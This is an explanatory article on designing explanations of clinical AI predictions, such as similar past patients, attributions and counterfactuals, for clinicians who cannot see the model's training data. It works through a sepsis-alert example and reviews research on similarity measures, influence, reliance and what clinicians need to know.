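# Designing explanations of AI predictions for clinicians who do not know the model's training data

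## What clinicians are shown, and what they do not know about the data

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. The first such systems, in the late 1950s, applied rules that experts had written. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes modern systems as a machine-learning model trained on electronic health records and a screen where clinicians see the patient's data, alerts, recommendations and sometimes an explanation. Some explanations show similar past patients, usually from the same records that trained the model. Clinicians seldom know which patients, measurements and diagnoses the model learned from, so it is hard for them to judge whether the past patients are relevant to the current one.

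Sepsis, a condition in which the body injures its own organs while responding to an infection, is a good example of the problem because many hospitals already use software to predict it. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model runs in hundreds of US hospitals, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration approved another sepsis warning system, which Johns Hopkins University developed and dozens of hospitals already use (HealthDay, *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors*, 2026).

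Suppose a doctor on a surgical ward opens the record of a 71-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. The clinical decision support system (CDSS) estimates her risk of sepsis within 24 hours at 60%, flags her as high risk, and lists three "similar past patients" below the score.

| | Current patient | Past patient 1 | Past patient 2 | Past patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 71, F | 68, M | 74, F | 70, F |
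| Reason for admission | Bowel surgery | Bowel surgery | Pneumonia | Hip fracture |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 112 | 115 | 108 | 110 |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 22 | 26 | 24 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Outcome | 60% risk of sepsis | Sepsis | Sepsis | Sepsis |

The patients here are invented, but the layout follows one in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025). Hou and Wang built a model that predicts from admission notes whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. One of the model's explanations showed the three most similar patients from the training data, and 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, evaluated that explanation.

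The doctor can check much of this screen. She can count the breaths again, repeat the lactate, examine the abdomen, and ask whether pain or fluid loss after surgery would account for the fast heart rate. She also knows from her training that a patient with pneumonia has a different source of infection from one with a leaking bowel. She cannot check the *underlying data model*, a term that covers which patients the data contain, which variables the hospital recorded, how it coded them, and how someone labelled the outcomes, including what counted as "sepsis" in the bottom row. She also cannot check how the software measured similarity.

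### How a model learns from past patients

A neural network, one common type of prediction model, starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Developers supply past cases, called *training examples*, each containing what a hospital recorded about a patient and what then happened to that patient. The computer runs the formula on each case, compares the result with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It goes through all the cases many times. The developers then stop adjusting the numbers and use the formula to estimate risk from a new patient's readings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 284,302 adult admissions to the University of Chicago between 2016 and 2022. The network estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within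 24 hours.

A trained model of this kind does not look up past patients when it produces a score. In Hou and Wang's system, a separate search uses a second trained network to find the three similar patients. Those three may therefore have influenced the score no more than thousands of others did.

Other systems do predict directly from the neighbours. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, predicted complications for primary care patients in Singapore who had diabetes, high blood pressure or raised blood lipids. They based each prediction on the ten most similar past patients, so if four of the ten had a complication, the new patient's risk was 40%. The similarity model was somewhat less accurate than the two best conventional models, with an area under the receiver operating curve (AUROC) of 0.718 against 0.764 and 0.766.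 AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. However, the list of similar patients fully accounts for the similarity model's prediction. On the screen, such a list looks much the same whether or not the system used it to make the prediction.

Every step of training depends on choices that the doctor does not see, including which patients' data to use. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) built sepsis displays from the records of one academic medical centre in the northeastern United States. They kept patients who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care, and excluded data from after roughly the seventeenth day or after an order for comfort care only. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave a patient in her fourth week of intensive care without a counterpart in the data. *Performance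 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that version 2 of Epic's model is trained locally, so two hospitals that run the same product may have models trained on different patients.

The models also differ in the data they use. Brown and colleagues' model uses 55 structured variables, all demographics, laboratory results or vital signs, so it excludes a surgeon's written remark about a tender abdomen. Hou and Wang's model uses only the admission note, so it would exclude a lactate result from the second day.

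Outcome labels need a rule too, since no single test settles whether a patient had sepsis. *Subphenotyping sepsis based on organ interaction trajectory* (2025) inferred infection from antibiotic prescriptions and samples sent for culture. The antibiotics had to follow the sample within 72 hours, or the sample had to follow the antibiotics within 24 hours. The patient also needed at least 2 points on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. Sivaraman and colleagues identified suspected sepsis by requiring antibiotics and cultures within 24 hours of each other. A patient who started antibiotics 30 hours after the culture would therefore meet the first paper's timing rule but not theirs. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) relied on specialists, who reviewed each suspected case within hours and applied an older definition. The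 word "sepsis" in the bottom row of the screen could refer to any of these definitions.

Finally, someone has to decide what "similar" means. Fang and colleagues rescaled each of 69 variables to run from 0 to 1, multiplied it by a weight that three clinicians had agreed on, and computed

distance(A, B) = √ Σ (wᵢaᵢ − wᵢbᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' rescaled values on variable i, and wᵢ is its weight. The past patient at the smallest distance is the *nearest neighbour*. Years with a disease had a weight of 10 and the dose of a single drug a weight of 1. Because the formula squares the differences, the same rescaled gap counts a hundred times as much for the first as for the second. Missing values needed a decision as well. HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar control, was absent for 76.6% of patients, many of whom had no diabetes and no need of it, and the developers filled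 in a normal value. Two patients who never had the test therefore match on it perfectly.

Hou and Wang's software uses a network to turn each admission note into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the case. It measures how similar two patients are by the angle between their embeddings, so there are no weights that a clinician could read. The software then shows only past patients whose outcome matches the prediction. If the prediction is sepsis and all three patients shown developed it, that is no evidence that patients like this one usually do, because the filter would show only sepsis cases whatever the true rate.

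### Kinds of explanation

Showing similar patients is one way to explain why the system gave this score. Designers have several others, and the table applies each to the woman on the surgical ward.

| Kind | What it gives the clinician | What it might say about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input, or each part of an image, contributed to the prediction | Breathing rate and lactate raised the risk most; a normal white cell count lowered it |
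| Counterfactual | What would have to differ in the data for the prediction to change | With 16 breaths per minute and a lactate of 1.2, she would fall below the high-risk threshold |
| Example-based (or case-based) | Past cases, usually training examples, beside the prediction | These three patients had similar readings and developed sepsis |
| Prototype | A case typical of a diagnosis or outcome, whether or not it resembles this patient | A typical sepsis case: a 66-year-old with pneumonia, fever and low blood pressure |
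| Whole-model description | How the model behaves across all patients | Overall, the model gives most weight to lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary prose | Fast breathing and a raised lactate soon after bowel surgery suggest an abdominal infection |

Authors differ on what counts as an example-based explanation. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, include prototypes, counterfactuals and influential cases. An influential case is a training example whose removal would noticeably change the model or its prediction, so it need not resemble the patient. An example-based display can also summarise past cases instead of showing individuals. The sepsis treatment tool in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) coloured each treatment option by how often past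 clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

Attributions and counterfactuals can depend on the training data, even though they appear to describe only the patient. When Brown and colleagues computed attributions, they compared each reading with the median of 100 randomly drawn training cases, so "raised the risk" meant raised it relative to that median. Their counterfactuals also took replacement values from a random sample of 100 training cases. In one example, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplementary oxygen and a higher blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. This describes only how the model's output would change. A drug that slows the heart would change one of the inputs without treating an infection.

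Hou and Wang produced written rationales by giving GPT-4, a large language model, the admission note and the predicted outcome, and asking for the top three reasons for and against. GPT-4 had no part in making the prediction, so its reasons may be medically sound and still not describe how the predictive model reached its output.

### Trust, reliance and the aim of the design

An explanation can change a clinician's *trust* in a system or their *reliance* on it. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation where something is at stake, while reliance is acting on the system's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both in 223 dermatologists who classified pictures of skin lesions with AI advice. Trust predicted reliance,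 but it accounted for only 5.8% of the variation between participants. Asking clinicians whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its advice.

Studies have found that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice (*over-reliance*) and sometimes reject right advice (*under-reliance*). *Trust calibration* is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. For sepsis software, the right level of trust depends on where the user works. Version 2 of Epic's software had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 in a validation study of 227,091 hospital encounters across four US health systems. Results varied widely between institutions, and the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, was low. A doctor who took each alert as a diagnosis would trust the software too much, and one who moved to another hospital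 might have to adjust their level of trust.

Researchers often measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor on the surgical ward first estimates the patient's risk of sepsis at 20%. The system displays 60%, and she revises her estimate to 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward the system's prediction. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, 1 means she adopted the system's prediction, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the prediction, because the denominator is zero.

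The formula does not include the correct answer, so the same 0.25 can be a step towards the right answer or away from it. How to interpret it depends on which cases the researchers include. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked healthcare providers to estimate patients' chances of a heart attack, and analysed the answers of 28. They used only patients whom the algorithm had classified correctly. The weight of advice was higher when the system gave an explanation, but every move towards the advice was also a move towards the truth, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. Küper and colleagues made the advice wrong on 5 of their 24 cases, so they could compare how far the dermatologists followed good and bad advice. They also had to define when an estimate on a sliding scale was right, and chose above 60 for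 a malignant lesion and 40 or below for a benign one. Sepsis scores need a similar rule, because a patient with a 60% risk may stay well.

An explanation should help clinicians follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which Küper and colleagues call appropriate reliance. For instance, it might let a doctor notice that the "similar" patients it shows have little in common with hers. An explanation that makes every prediction more persuasive does not help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, however much they like it.

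Sivaraman and colleagues think this aim is too narrow. They watched 25 physicians decide on treatment for difficult sepsis cases. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display that mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no AI. Mentioning an option changed the physicians' reasoning whether or not the display recommended it, and counting accepted and rejected advice would miss that effect. The objection is strongest for treatment, where several plans may be defensible and nobody knows afterwards which was best. A sepsis warning is closer to a prediction that can be checked the next day, so the aim holds there, though the sensible response to a doubtful warning may be another blood test.

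A designer who accepts the aim first works out why clinicians cannot judge the examples, and then finds out what they know and need. Next, the designer chooses an explanation, decides how to display the examples, and describes the training data. Finally, the designer adds safeguards against over-reliance and tests the result with clinicians.

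## Why clinicians cannot tell whether a training example is relevant

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each clinician imagined an unexpected alert, such as a warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest, and discussed what would help them judge it. The researchers asked whether examples of similar patients would be useful and, if so, what a similar patient would look like.

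The clinicians valued past cases for working out a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or emergency work, where they may have very little time to act. Some were curious about similar patients mainly to learn how colleagues had treated them and how they fared. They also observed that patients with very different clinical courses can have the same outcome, and that patients with similar courses can have different outcomes.

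*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) summarises the interviews more strongly, saying that example-based explanations are less helpful because they depend on a definition of similarity and because patients who seem alike may have very different outcomes. In the original study, lack of time put the clinicians off, and defining similarity was a problem researchers had yet to solve. The interviewees were ten people from one children's hospital, all familiar with machine-learning tools, so their answers cannot establish how common either view is. But even a doctor with enough time would struggle to judge the three past patients on the sepsis screen, because the screen does not define similarity and leaves out several other things.

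### The hidden measure of similarity

Take a patient aged 60 with a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L, and two past cases that the software might show beside her.

| | Age | Lactate (mmol/L) | Distance in raw units | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current patient | 60 | 4.0 | | |
| Case A | 62 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Case B | 75 | 3.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

In raw units, case A lies at a distance of √(2² + 2.0²) = 2.8 and case B at √(15² + 0.1²) = 15.0. Case A is the nearest neighbour because one year of age counts as much as 1 mmol/L of lactate. Designers often avoid this by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among patients. If the standard deviations are 15 years and 1.0 mmol/L, the distances become √(0.13² + 2.0²) = 2.0 for case A and √(1.0² + 0.1²) = 1.0 for case B, so case B becomes the nearest.

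The laboratory's units can also determine which case ranks first. Some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL, which makes every value about nine times larger than in mmol/L. The unscaled distances would then be 18.1 and 15.0, and case B would rank first without any rescaling.

A doctor who suspects sepsis would probably choose case B, since a lactate near 4 is a warning sign and 2.0 is close to normal. She can see the difference and overrule the software because there are only two variables to compare. She could not do this with Fang and colleagues' system, which uses 69 variables, because two patients may match on the few shown on screen and differ on many of the rest.

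Even if clinicians knew the distance between a past patient and the current one, they could not be sure the past patient was relevant, because the same distance can mean different things for different patients. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against case-based explanation, illustrates this with the model's decision boundary, the line between patients it labels high-risk and those it does not. Two patients far from the boundary can differ by a given amount and still receive the same label, but the same difference between patients close to the boundary may put them on opposite sides of it.

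Embeddings make the measure even harder to inspect, because no single number in an embedding stands for age or lactate. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined what the embeddings of ten models for microscope images of tissue treat as similar. They took 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours, then divided the number that showed the same type of cancer by the number that came from the same centre. A ratio above 1 means that more neighbours shared the patch's cancer type than its medical centre.

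Only one of the ten models scored above 1, at 1.2. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and the models' embeddings reflected those differences. The effect was extreme in Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour method using its embeddings confused breast cancer with colon cancer, the closest misleading neighbours came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. A pathologist shown one of those neighbours as an explanation could not tell that it counted as similar largely because it came from the same hospital.

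### Variables that the data leave out

Distance also depends on what the hospital recorded. If nobody had measured lactate in the example above, the rescaled distances would fall to 0.13 for case A and 1.0 for case B, and case A would be the nearest neighbour again. If the hospital had recorded lactate but not age, case B would be the nearest. Dodge describes this as flattening. Removing a variable is like looking at a three-dimensional object's shadow, in which points that were far apart can land next to each other. Each missing variable removes a term from the sum under the square root, so if nothing else in the formula changes, leaving variables out can only make two patients look more alike.

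People without technical training notice this problem when they see examples. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study in which 19 people thought aloud about fictional automated decisions. In one case, a system turned down an employee for promotion and gave a former employee's poor performance as the explanation. A participant objected that "there could've been other influencing factors" in the former employee's case.

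A doctor can go further than that participant and name the factors. For the woman on the surgical ward, the doctor would want to know whether each past patient had a tender abdomen, what the surgeon found during the operation, and how soon antibiotics started. Treatment matters especially because it comes between the readings and the outcome. For example, a past patient with the same readings who never developed sepsis may have had antibiotics within the hour.

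A clinician can allow for a missing factor only if she knows it is missing. If the screen does not show a factor, the model may never have had it, or the model may have used it and the designers left it off the display. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians would accept a model that sometimes fell short if it was clear why, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. In interviews by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), summarised by Röber and colleagues, practitioners also wanted to know what the data contained and how recent the model was.

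### Who is in the data, and who labelled them

Suppose the screen lists the ten nearest neighbours and seven of them had sepsis. A clinician can read this as a risk of roughly 70% only if the training data had the same mix of patients as the ward, but developers often change the mix. When an outcome is rare, they may include extra cases of it so that the model has enough to learn from.

Say that half of the training cases had sepsis, while only 5% of patients on the ward develop it. The training data then contain one patient without sepsis for every patient with it, and the ward has 19. Each of the three neighbours without sepsis should therefore count 19 times as much as each of the seven with it:

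risk = 7 / (7 + 3 × 19) = 7 / 64 ≈ 11%

The calculation assumes that the training data and the ward differ only in the proportion of patients who have sepsis, and that patients with and without sepsis otherwise resemble their counterparts on the ward. If the developers took their sepsis cases from intensive care and the rest from ordinary wards, that assumption fails and there is no simple correction.

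An 11% risk is still twice the ward's average, so the neighbours provide some information, but less than they seem to because there are only ten of them. If the ten were a random sample of such patients, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%, or from about 3% to 42% after the same correction. A clinician would see the same list of neighbours whether the right answer was 70% or 11%.

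The outcome labels may also be wrong. If the developers inferred sepsis from antibiotics and cultures, some of the seven may have received both as a precaution and turned out to have something else. One of the three labelled as not having sepsis may have that label only because nobody took a culture. Suppose the doctor would reject two of the seven sepsis labels if she could read the patients' notes. With the other figures unchanged, the estimate becomes 5 / (5 + 5 × 19) = 5%, which is the ward's average, so she learns nothing about this patient from the neighbours.

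### Whether the example affected the prediction

Even a well-chosen, correctly labelled past patient may have had no special influence on the prediction. An explanation's *soundness* is how accurately it describes the way the model reached its output. A list of neighbours is sound when the system predicts by counting those neighbours, as Fang and colleagues' system did. For a neural network, the list's soundness depends partly on how the software picked the cases.

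The simplest method picks the past patient whose recorded variables are nearest to the current patient's, as in the lactate example. It does not use the model, so it would return the same patient if the hospital replaced the model. A second method picks the past patient whose embedding in the model is nearest. This choice depends on how the model represents patients, but *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) notes that this similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence on the prediction.

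The third method looks for influence directly. It asks how the prediction would change if a given past patient had been absent from training:

influence = prediction after training on all patients − prediction after training without that patient

For Brown and colleagues' network, an exact answer for every past patient would require training the model again 284,302 times. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual way round this. An *influence function* estimates what would happen if one training case counted very slightly more, without any retraining. In the notation of Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, the estimate is

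influence ≈ g · H⁻¹g′

Here g′ is the gradient for the past patient, which measures how the model's error for that patient changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes, and g is the same for the current patient. H describes how the training error curves as those numbers change. The result is large when training on the past patient moved the numbers in a direction that strongly affects the error for the current patient.

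Patients whom the model got badly wrong have the most influence on its predictions. Suppose the training data include a 30-year-old man who had a lactate of 8 from a seizure and did not have sepsis. Training on his case would make the network treat lactate as slightly weaker evidence of sepsis, which would lower the score of the woman on the surgical ward and of many others. He could be among the most influential patients in the data, even though no doctor would call him similar to her. Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw this pattern in text classifiers, where the same kind of high-error examples dominated the influence rankings for many test cases.

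Hanawa and colleagues compared the methods on benchmark classification tasks. They checked whether each method ranked the training cases differently for a trained model and for an untrained one with random parameters. If the rankings are the same, they do not reflect what the model learned. They then checked how often the top-ranked case belonged to the class the model predicted.

| How the software picks the case | Does the ranking depend on the trained model? | Top case belongs to the predicted class |
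|---|---|---|
| Nearest in the raw variables (straight-line distance) | No | 62% |
| Nearest in the embedding (angle, last layer) | Yes | 89% |
| Highest influence function | Yes | 37% |
| Most similar gradient (angle) | Yes | over 99% |

The last method compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their size, so a case the model badly misjudged no longer ranks first just because its gradient is large. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this method, but their second check measures whether an example will seem plausible, and a plausible example may have hardly affected the model.

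Removing the chosen cases and retraining the model is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between rankings by embedding and rankings by gradient. Yet when they removed the 500 nearest neighbours from the training data of a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, its confidence in its original answer fell by 0.43 to 0.54, depending on the distance measure. It fell by 0.53 when they removed the 500 most influential cases and by 0.02 when they removed 500 at random. The neighbours therefore mattered as a large group, but a clinical screen shows only three or ten cases, and removing 50 neighbours lowered confidence by 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for 50 random cases.

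Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result for similarity in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks, removed a tenth of the tasks, retrained it, and measured its average AUROC on 22 real datasets. Removing the tasks with the highest estimated influence lowered AUROC by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for random removal. Removing the tasks that the model represented most similarly to the real data raised it by 0.002. The two experiments measured different things, since neighbours may support one prediction without affecting average performance. Neither used patient records, so it is still unknown how much a displayed patient typically contributes to a clinical prediction.

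A past patient who was influential in one training run may be less so in the next. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training starts from random numbers and takes the cases in random order, so two runs on the same patients can produce different models. Similarity is also faster to compute than influence. On a 2015 graphics processor, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes to compute influence for one prediction across five layers of a language model, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second to find similar training examples.

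Some newer systems include similar patients' cases in the model's input. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), for example, describes a medical assistant, built on a large language model, that retrieves such cases along with clinical guidelines. A retrieved case can affect the answer even if the model never trained on it. The doctor still needs to know how the software measured similarity and which patients' records it searched.

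### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

Dodge concludes from problems like these that designers should not use case-based explanations unless the system itself predicts from nearest neighbours. Dodge argues that distance is a weak guide to meaning, that people dislike these explanations, that a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that the method limits designers to data they can show.

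The evidence that people dislike case-based explanations comes mainly from two non-clinical studies of fairness. After their laboratory sessions, Binns and colleagues ran two online experiments with fictional decisions. In one, 65 people compared four explanations of the same loan or insurance decision. They rated the case-based explanation lower for fairness of process and choice of factors, most consistently when compared with an explanation of what would have changed the outcome. In the other, 325 people each saw only one style of explanation or none, and the differences largely disappeared. A clinician who uses one system at work is closer to the people in the second experiment.

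In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 online workers a model's real predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. After adjustment for their prior views, the workers rated case-based explanations as less fair than two styles that described the whole model, but the differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Another result favoured examples. Some predictions would have flipped if the defendant's race had been different, and participants who saw case-based explanations tended to lower their fairness ratings for those predictions more than participants who saw the model's weights, though this difference was also marginal (p = 0.07).

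Both studies were about whether a decision was fair to the person it affected. A doctor has to decide whether a warning is right and what to do about it, so she might judge examples quite differently. Dodge also cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, fewer than five of which adequately tested whether the examples helped users. This lack of testing is a good reason to doubt claims that examples work, but it also weakens the claim that users dislike them.

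The argument about evidence is stronger. For each defendant, Dodge and colleagues looked up the people in the training data who matched the defendant on every variable the model used. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those matching people had the outcome the model predicted. For 24%, including some of the same cases, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports a prediction either way. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight that applies to everybody, so its prediction can differ from the outcome that most people had in a small group of matching people.

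We should not assume that the 16% figure holds in hospitals. The model used five coarse variables, such as age in ten-year bands, so exact matches were common. In a model with 55 laboratory results and vital signs, almost no patient has an exact match in the data. The contradiction can still occur among near neighbours, and Dodge regards an explanation that contains it as self-refuting. The paper adds that even citing neighbours who agree with the prediction is "proof by example", a known fallacy. This standard is too high for medicine, where doctors routinely act on evidence short of proof. They need to know how strong the evidence is, and the calculation with seven neighbours out of ten shows how far a bare count can mislead them about that.

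Showing training examples is especially difficult in hospitals, where designers need continued access to the training records and permission to show them. Removing names may not make the records anonymous, because staff who worked on the ward at the time could recognize a patient from the combination of her age, operation and admission date.

### What medical knowledge can and cannot make up for

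Unlike the online workers, clinicians can draw on patients they have treated. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that explanation by example suits clinicians because they often recall typical cases when they make judgments. Dodge accepts that people naturally reason from past cases, but points out that they retrieve a case, apply it, and then revise the conclusion to fit the new situation, while the software does only the first two steps. A doctor who remembers a patient also knows how ill he looked, which treatment he had, and whether the diagnosis was right. A training example shown as a row of readings and an outcome gives her much less to revise with.

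Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, measured the effect of familiarity with the subject. Their 96 English-speaking participants judged whether a neural network had correctly read handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and half were in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. Each digit appeared beside its three nearest neighbours from the training data. For each script, the network had read 12 digits correctly and 9 wrongly.

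Participants identified 77% of the network's errors with the familiar numerals and 43% with the Kannada ones. They were much better at recognising when the network was right, at nearly 100% and 90% respectively. When the network had misread a Kannada numeral, they still found the examples fairly helpful, rating them 3.7 out of 5 on average, slightly above the 3.5 for errors with familiar numerals. Every participant saw examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples helped or harmed. But seeing three neighbours was not enough to replace knowledge of how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

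A doctor knows about patients in the way the participants knew about familiar digits. But the embedding, the sampling and the labels are as unfamiliar to her as the Kannada digits were to them. Even with familiar digits, participants who had read such numerals since childhood missed nearly a quarter of the errors.

Her medical knowledge does let her notice bad neighbours. On the sepsis screen, one of the three "similar" patients came in with pneumonia and another with a hip fracture, and she can see that neither had bowel surgery. Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this use of neighbours with physicians, using a display of neighbouring heartbeat recordings.

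When a clinician is shown a neighbour (a similar training example) that doesn't resemble her patient, whether she should distrust the prediction depends on how the system works. If it predicts by counting neighbours, the prediction is poor when the neighbours are. If a neural network made the prediction and a separate search found the examples, the network may have learned from hundreds of patients who, like hers, had bowel surgery but whom the search missed. Rejecting the score would then be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to accept a bad score because the search happened to find three convincing patients.

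The choice of examples can raise or lower trust. *Caution to the Exemplars* (Leemann, Rong and colleagues, 2023) tested how 320 people judged explanations of a model's output on either clear-cut or disputable cases. Clear-cut cases helped participants recognise highly implausible explanations, but also raised their trust in explanations that were merely plausible. The result applies only indirectly to clinical displays, because participants were auditing explanations rather than looking at similar training examples.

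Neighbouring training patients whose outcome contradicts the prediction may be the most useful to a doctor, because they suggest that the case is doubtful. Hou and Wang's outcome filter removes them. Without the filter, the doctor would see, for example, that three of the ten nearest patients never developed sepsis. She would still need to know how common sepsis was in the training data and on her ward to estimate her patient's risk from that count.

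## Finding out what the users know and need to know

A doctor on a ward round would not have time to read all of this, from the similarity measure to the rule behind each sepsis label. The designer therefore has to find out which facts would change a clinician's judgement, and which ones clinicians wrongly assume they already know. The obvious method is to ask clinicians, but people rarely request information that they do not suspect exists.

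Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, set out a procedure for this and tried it on a CDSS for child health. For the sepsis warning, it would run as follows:

1. Study the decision. Who sees the warning, what can they do about it, and when would an explanation help?
2. List every piece of information that an explanation might contain.
3. Give clinicians a realistic patient and have them rate each piece of information.
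4. Draft a display for each need.
5. Have clinicians rate the drafts, using the same patient.

### A worked case with six paediatricians

To study the decision, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues drew 20 candidate pieces of information from the literature on medical diagnosis. With an experienced paediatrician, they wrote a case about Miriam, a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Her file contained notes of a conversation with her and her mother, and two questionnaires completed by her mother and one by a teacher. It suggested ADHD but left some doubt.

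Six Dutch paediatricians read the file, and all six diagnosed ADHD. They had almost 19 years' experience on average and no familiarity with CDSSs. They then imagined a system giving an unexplained diagnosis, first of ADHD and then of "no abnormality". For each diagnosis, they rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to be able to ask for each of the 20 pieces of information. The researchers could therefore compare what clinicians want to know when a system's diagnosis matches their own and when it doesn't.

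The answers hardly differed. Every paediatrician gave the same seven pieces of information a 4 or 5 in both situations. The researchers then grouped the 20 pieces into 12 reusable designs, which they call patterns. Each pattern states what the user needs to know and gives an example screen.

| Pattern | What the clinician would learn | Rated 4 or 5 by everyone, whether or not the system agreed? |
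|---|---|---|
| Class information | What the condition is and how common it is | No |
| Available and relevant information | Which patient information the system used, and what matters for this type of diagnosis | Yes, for the information used |
| Certainty | How certain the system is | Yes |
| Supporting and contradicting information | The evidence for and against the diagnosis | Yes, for both |
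| Feature value origin | How the system determined that a sign was present or absent | No |
| Alternative classifications | Other conceivable diagnoses | Yes |
| Contrastive explanation and thresholds | Why this diagnosis and not another, and at what value it would change | No |
| Counterfactuals for the diagnosis | The likely diagnosis if one finding had been different | No |
| Counterfactuals for certainty | What further information would make the system more certain | Yes |
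| Comparison to other cases | The diagnoses of similar patients, and how this patient compares with them | No |
| Comparison to typical cases | A typical patient with the diagnosis, and how this patient compares | No |
| Performance on similar cases | How well the system has done on similar patients | Yes |

All six paediatricians wanted to know how well the system had performed on similar patients, but they disagreed about whether they wanted to see those patients' cases. They responded more favourably to the draft displays in the second round, when they looked at all 12 in a booklet and rated each against six statements. According to the paper's results, the similar-case display was the only one that all six rated 4 for improving their decisions, but the discussion attributes the unanimous approval to the typical-case display. The finding is therefore weak support for either display.

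The paediatricians also expected their needs to change as they gained experience with the system. They thought that evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the system's certainty, would stay important, but that they would care less about which information it used and what diagnoses similar patients had received. A designer might therefore show similar cases automatically to new users and only on request to experienced ones. However, the paediatricians made this prediction without having used such a system, and a clinician's familiarity with it would be out of date once the hospital retrained the model on other patients.

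None of the 20 pieces of information covered which patients the model had learned from, who had labelled them, or how the software measured similarity. The researchers had told the paediatricians that the system learned from large amounts of patient data and depended on what people had registered. Yet after the second round, all six said they wanted no further information. Their answer shows only that the list covered the needs they could think of, and they may have had others.

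### What later interviews add

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with seven intensive care doctors and nurses in Bristol about two invented patients, a 32-year-old woman recovering from sepsis and a 68-year-old man getting worse again after pneumonia. Before discussing AI, the interviewers asked the clinicians what information mattered most to their decision about each patient, and how staffing and time would affect it.

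The participants wanted vital signs and blood results, preferably as trends, but these were not enough to decide whether to discharge someone from intensive care. They also stood at the end of the bed and looked at the patient. They considered whether the patient had returned to intensive care several times before, and whether a suitable ward had a free bed and enough staff. One nurse said that patients often stayed longer because no suitable bed was available.

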